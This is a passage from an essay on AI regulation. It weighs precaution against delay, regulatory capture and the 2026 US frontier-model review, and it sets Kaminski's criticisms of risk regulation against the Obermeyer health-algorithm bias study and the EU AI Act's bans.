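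The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong forms of precaution can forbid both action and inaction. A government that refuses to accept any unproven risk must reject a nuclear reactor because it might melt down, but must also reject going without one because people would burn more coal. Similarly, releasing a new AI model might help someone start a pandemic, while withholding it might leave the world without a vaccine. Kolt accepts this objection and adds the example of pandemic lockdowns, some of which did harm by making medical care harder to get. But Sunstein makes an exception when some outcomes are catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to them. Kolt thinks AI may be such a case, as do Arbel and colleagues.

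Winter and Bullock are not persuaded. They point out that powerful AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so restricting it may risk just as much. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely overall, because research would continue in authoritarian countries.

Arbel and colleagues reply that a government could relax its rules if an emergency arose that only AI could solve. That would help if a finished model were waiting for approval, but not if the rules had discouraged developers from building one. They also argue that people will go on innovating without extremely capable AI, and that future generations can always choose to speed up its development. This may be true of humanity as a whole, but later progress would not help people who die of disease in the meantime.

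Sunstein's objection is much stronger against a ban than against a short review. The public usually loses about a month of benefits from a month's delay, but a ban could deprive it of every benefit the technology would have brought. People who favour precaution therefore have a good case when they ask for modest, temporary measures.

### Who gains from the rules

The people who write and enforce a rule may not be trying to balance costs and benefits for the public. *Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Even a rule written in good faith can benefit the largest companies if it is harder on their smaller rivals. Suppose every developer must spend $20 million a year on compliance. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 40% for one with $50 million. *Boiler Wrecks* notes that federal meat inspection had this effect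 after 1906, creating barriers for small packers.

Kolt cites a study of Google's app store which found that the European Union's data protection law significantly reduced the number of apps. The loss of some of those apps may have been justified because they misused people's data, but consumers also lost some choice.

*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) raises several concerns about AI licensing. Several AI companies had called for licensing, and the paper suggests that they may have done so because they feared competition. The number of organisations lobbying on AI in the United States grew from 30 in 2017 to 158 in 2022. In other fields, licensing can reduce employment and raise prices without necessarily improving quality. The paper also doubts that the government could run a licensing system, since fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs were taking government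 jobs. An agency without its own experts has to rely on information from the companies it regulates.

They preferred to begin with mandatory incident reporting, independent auditors under government supervision, and stronger powers for existing agencies. These measures are cheaper than licensing, and officials would learn a good deal from them. But incidents are reported only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the first serious one is a catastrophe.

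The American government's voluntary review of frontier models prompted a similar complaint in September 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the review's framework. They argued that sharing it only with the largest companies could lead to capture and entrench those companies' models. The signatories included the R Street Institute, which opposes licensing AI, and Public Citizen, which wants binding safety standards. The companies with access included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to an article republished by the AI Now Institute. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of its briefings.

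Participation is voluntary, and nobody has yet shown that a small company has lost business because of the secrecy. But a developer that knows what the government will test can prepare for it, and customers may come to trust only models that have passed. Publishing the procedure but not the test questions would remove most of this advantage. In August, a U.S. Senate letter (2026) had already urged the administration to work with Congress on a public framework, so that companies and their customers could understand the rules.

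### Keeping the rules small and easy to change

The simplest protection for small companies is a size threshold. A company with $50 million in revenue, for example, would fall well below California's threshold and avoid the heaviest duties in SB 53. Such a threshold can even help small companies compete, but it also exempts any that build something dangerous.

A threshold does little to stop large companies from influencing the regulator. To limit that influence, *Boiler Wrecks* suggests copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors have offices inside the plants but report to administrators outside. It also recommends outside advisers with strict rules on conflicts of interest, like those the FDA uses.

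An *expiry clause* ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, which should keep a rule from lasting longer than it is needed. Britain's experience with cars suggests that legislators may renew a rule even after it is outdated. The Motor Car Act of 1903, which introduced driving licences and raised the speed limit to 20 miles an hour, was due to expire at the end of 1906. Parliament kept extending it until a new law replaced it in 1930, by which time cars could go several times faster than the limit. A divided legislature may also let a useful safety law lapse because its members can't agree to renew it.

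People who want less regulation also propose time limits. Americans for Prosperity (2026) and its allies support a temporary federal override of state AI laws, arguing that it would give Congress time to act without settling the matter before people understand the technology. Winter and Bullock oppose overriding state laws before a federal rule exists to replace them. They think Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023, would be unlikely to reverse a broad override or to follow it with substantial rules of its own.

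Winter and Bullock's proposal, radical optionality, directly answers Collingridge's dilemma. Governments would avoid heavy rules for now, but spend almost without limit on building the ability to regulate well later. They would require developers to report on their models, protect employees who reveal dangers, hire far more experts, test models themselves and help companies guard against theft. Winter and Bullock think these measures would barely slow innovation. For example, a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government an email every few months. Winter and Bullock would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money on a measure, because the benefits could be enormous if it worked.

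They acknowledge that officials with new powers may be tempted to use them too soon, and they rely on elected politicians to prevent this. But an unprepared government can overreact too. Less than two months after their essay appeared, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its sudden export order, the kind of clumsy intervention they had warned about.

Spending on expertise can also change the result of the decision rule. Suppose the government spent an extra $10 million per model on reviewers, and this cut the review from 30 days to 15 while still catching half of all dangerous models. The delay would then cost the public $75 million less. The FDA's reviews became faster in much the same way after 1992.

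Better reviewers still need the legal power to act on what they find. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model passing a certain test of hacking ability. Congress would have to write the trigger into law beforehand, because it could hardly pass a bill in the few weeks between a bad test result and a planned release.

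## What risk regulation leaves out

Some critics accept the need for rules before harm occurs but think that risk regulation requires too little of AI developers. A risk regulator tries to reduce the total amount of harm, but an AI system that does little harm in total can still wrong somebody badly. Kaminski, who makes this case most fully, argues that lawmakers who borrow methods from environmental and safety law also take on those methods' known weaknesses, which she calls "policy baggage".

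### Kaminski's criticisms

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a video. Kaminski thinks a risk regulator would in many ways understand the crash better than the prosecutors did. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one and overridden the Volvo's automatic braking, which would have prevented the collision 17 times out of 20 in Volvo's tests. But anyone who studies the crash this way has tacitly accepted that self-driving cars will be on the roads and will kill some people.

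Kaminski's first criticism in *The Developing Law of AI* (2023) is that risk regulation tends to assume people will use a technology, and then tries to repair it. Her example is facial recognition. Researchers found that programs trained on white men's faces were notably bad at identifying Black women. Better training data might correct that, but it would also make the programs better at tracking people through a city. Other systems may be beyond repair, such as hiring programs that supposedly detect an applicant's personality but have no scientific basis.

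Officials also find it easier to regulate harms they can count. An agency can measure how often facial recognition misidentifies people and then set a limit, but it has no obvious way to measure what is lost when people avoid a protest because cameras might identify them.

A third problem is that experts may present a political choice as a technical one, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls the "science charade". Suppose that 60 of 100 men who apply for a job are qualified, and 40 of 100 women are. A program that selects every qualified applicant makes no mistakes about either sex but chooses more men. One that selects 50 of each must reject ten qualified men and accept ten unqualified women. A statistician can explain this conflict but can't determine which program is fair. Kaminski objects that the EU's AI Act leaves many such questions to private standards bodies.

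Risk regulation also rarely compensates the people it fails to protect. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, but a safety rule for test cars would not have compensated them. Kaminski adds that lawsuits give injured people a hearing and sometimes uncover documents that regulators never saw.

Finally, regulators can treat a danger they can't measure as if it didn't exist. In one of Kaminski's examples, officials assumed that buried nuclear waste would stay where it was, though they knew they couldn't be sure. The rock turned out to have cracks that let water through, and plutonium can travel in water. A regulator who assumed that a general-purpose model had no dangerous abilities beyond those found in tests would make the same mistake.

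### A health-care algorithm that passed the obvious checks

Many American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

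The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, as a substitute for how much care the patient would need. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. Accurate cost predictions therefore made Black patients look healthier than they were.

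The table shows how the product would have done in a fairly careful risk assessment. An assessor would likely make the first three checks.

| Check | Result | Apparent problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the software use the patient's race? | No | No |
| Do Black and White patients with the same score cost about the same? | Yes: $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score | No |
| Can a doctor add patients whom the software did not select automatically? | Yes, above the 55th percentile | No |
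| Are Black and White patients with the same score equally ill? | No: 4.8 and 3.8 chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | Yes |

In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues corrected the mistake by replacing healthier White patients in the top group with sicker Black patients from below it until the last patients admitted were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

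The doctors' reviews raised the share of Black patients among those enrolled only slightly, to 19.2% from the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. A rule that only required human oversight would therefore have done little to correct the bias.

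This case supports some of Kaminski's criticisms better than others. The researchers were able to count the harm, but an assessor who accepted the vendor's choice of what to predict would have missed it. That choice was partly political. Selecting expensive patients might be reasonable for a programme meant to save money, but not for one meant to help the sickest people. Patients had no say in which purpose came first.

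Kaminski also points out that the researchers wanted to repair the software rather than stop hospitals from using it. The repair worked fairly well in this case. When the vendor checked its own national data, it found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Having the software predict a combination of health and cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

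The repair didn't help patients the software had already passed over. A right to sue could have brought them compensation, and their lawyers could have demanded data that outside researchers rarely get. But most of these patients would never have known that the software had scored them, and each would have had to show that extra care would have kept her healthier. American law was another obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that individuals can't sue under the main civil rights law on federally funded programmes unless the discrimination was intentional. A suit under that law over software that ignored race would probably have failed.

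A ban on all software of this kind would have prevented the bias, but the hospital would still have had more sick patients than places. We don't know whether its doctors would have chosen more fairly without the scores. A narrower ban, on using predicted cost as a measure of medical need, would have removed the main cause and left the useful part of the product. But lawmakers could have written that ban only after someone noticed the problem.

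### Four models of risk regulation

Kaminski distinguishes at least four models of risk regulation and argues that much of the disagreement over AI laws comes from people wanting different models.

American agencies developed *quantitative assessment* between the 1960s and the 1980s. Officials estimate the probability and size of a harm and usually compare the benefit of reducing it with the cost. The agency then has to defend its figures, which the EPA failed to do for its asbestos rule.

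The second model is the *environmental impact statement*. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must describe the effects of a major project and let the public comment before work begins. This makes the agency somewhat accountable to the public, but it can still report that a new road will destroy a wetland, read the objections and build the road anyway. The agency also prepares the statement once, at the start, which suits a road better than software that changes every few months.

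Kaminski traces the British model to a 2005 government review by Philip Hampton. Under this model, a regulator rates companies or activities as high, medium or low risk and concentrates its inspections on those rated high. Companies answer to the regulator, which decides how much risk to tolerate. Kaminski thinks the EU's AI Act is clearly based on this model.

The last model is *corporate risk management*, in which a company looks for risks throughout a product's life and reduces them. The voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) follows this model. Employees know the product well and can keep checking it after release, but they answer to their managers, and the public may never see what they find.

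The health-care software could have fared quite differently under each model.

| Model | Who would have judged the software | What could have exposed the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative assessment | A government agency | An estimate of the illness left untreated, if the agency thought to make one |
| Environmental impact statement | A public body planning to use it | A patients' group asking why the hospital predicted cost instead of illness |
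| British allocation of effort | The vendor, checked by a regulator | An inspection, if the regulator ranked the software as high-risk |
| Corporate risk management | The vendor | An employee whose managers were willing to listen |

The models can also conflict. An employee may write less frankly about a product's faults if the report will be public, so publication can weaken the company's own checks. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress, tried to balance frank reporting with public oversight by keeping full assessments private while the government published summaries. Most of the AI laws Kaminski studied relied on corporate risk management or a mild version of the British model. She says many people who call for "impact assessments" have the environmental model in mind, so they may get a law that requires "impact assessments" but provides little public oversight.

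### Testing the reply on the EU's AI Act

Kaminski wants to add to risk regulation rather than abandon it, and she agrees that rules made in advance can include bans, public participation and enforceable rights. Her suggestions include licences that officials can revoke, bans on systems that don't work, public rule-making on what counts as discrimination, and a right to contest an AI system's decision. The EU's AI Act is a good test of whether a law based on risk can provide such measures.

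The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the Act bans, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. That ban should cover some of the hiring programs that Kaminski objects to.

The AI Act's ninth ban took effect on December 2, 2026. It covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, as well as systems that produce child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For images of adults, the ban depends on consent, so officials don't have to count victims or put a price on humiliation, and making the product more accurate doesn't excuse it.

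The bans are narrow, though. One restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places but doesn't cover use by private companies. Kaminski criticised this gap in an earlier draft. Other laws, such as the EU's data protection law, may fill part of it.

For high-risk systems that remain legal, the Act requires providers to consider risks to fundamental rights, and many public bodies and some companies must assess those risks before using a system. Evidence of their ability to do this is discouraging so far. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers and users of AI in areas such as asylum, policing and employment. None of them assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly checked data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, though some also looked for bias.

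That finding rests on only 38 interviews in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before the duty applied, and the EU has since postponed it. They show how much organisations had to learn, not that the law has failed. Several interviewees expected the law to help them build better systems.

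FRA also found a possible loophole. A provider can exempt its own system from the high-risk rules by deciding that it performs only a "preparatory" or narrow procedural task. FRA gives the example of software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help officials work out where she comes from. The provider might call this preparatory, but if the software is wrong and nobody corrects it, she could be refused protection. Providers have to register such decisions, but less of this information is public for systems used in policing, migration and asylum. FRA wants the Commission to interpret the exemption narrowly and to remove parts of it if providers abuse it.

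Individual rights are weaker than the bans. The draft that Kaminski studied gave people affected by AI no rights of their own. The final Act lets them complain to an authority and, in many high-risk cases, demand an explanation of a decision, but it doesn't entitle them to damages. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. The new Product Liability Directive doesn't cover unfair rejection for a job, so the applicant would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law.

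### Which criticisms apply to all prior control

The complaint that regulators assume a technology will be used applies only to lighter controls, such as disclosure rules and duties to reduce risk. A licensing authority can refuse to approve a product, and a ban prohibits it entirely.

The preference for countable harms is also specific to certain rules, especially those with numerical thresholds. But it would still affect the frontier laws, which are strictest about the largest disasters. California's billion-dollar threshold excludes small break-ins, however much they cost together, and does not count the loss of privacy.

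Hidden political choices are harder to avoid, because anyone who writes a rule in advance, whether a reporting duty or a licence, must decide what risk is acceptable and who should bear it. The best remedy is to make that choice in public. Legislators did this when they banned sexual images made without consent, and HSE tried to do it when it published its limits for nuclear risk. A developer that sets its own threshold for catastrophe makes a similar choice in private.

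Two of the criticisms apply to every form of prior control, including bans. Lawmakers can't prohibit a use that nobody has thought of, and the EU added its ban on sexual images more than two years after the original Act became law. A rule that failed to prevent an injury also can't repair it. If a company breaks the new ban, the €35 million fine goes to public funds, and the woman in the picture has to bring her own claim.
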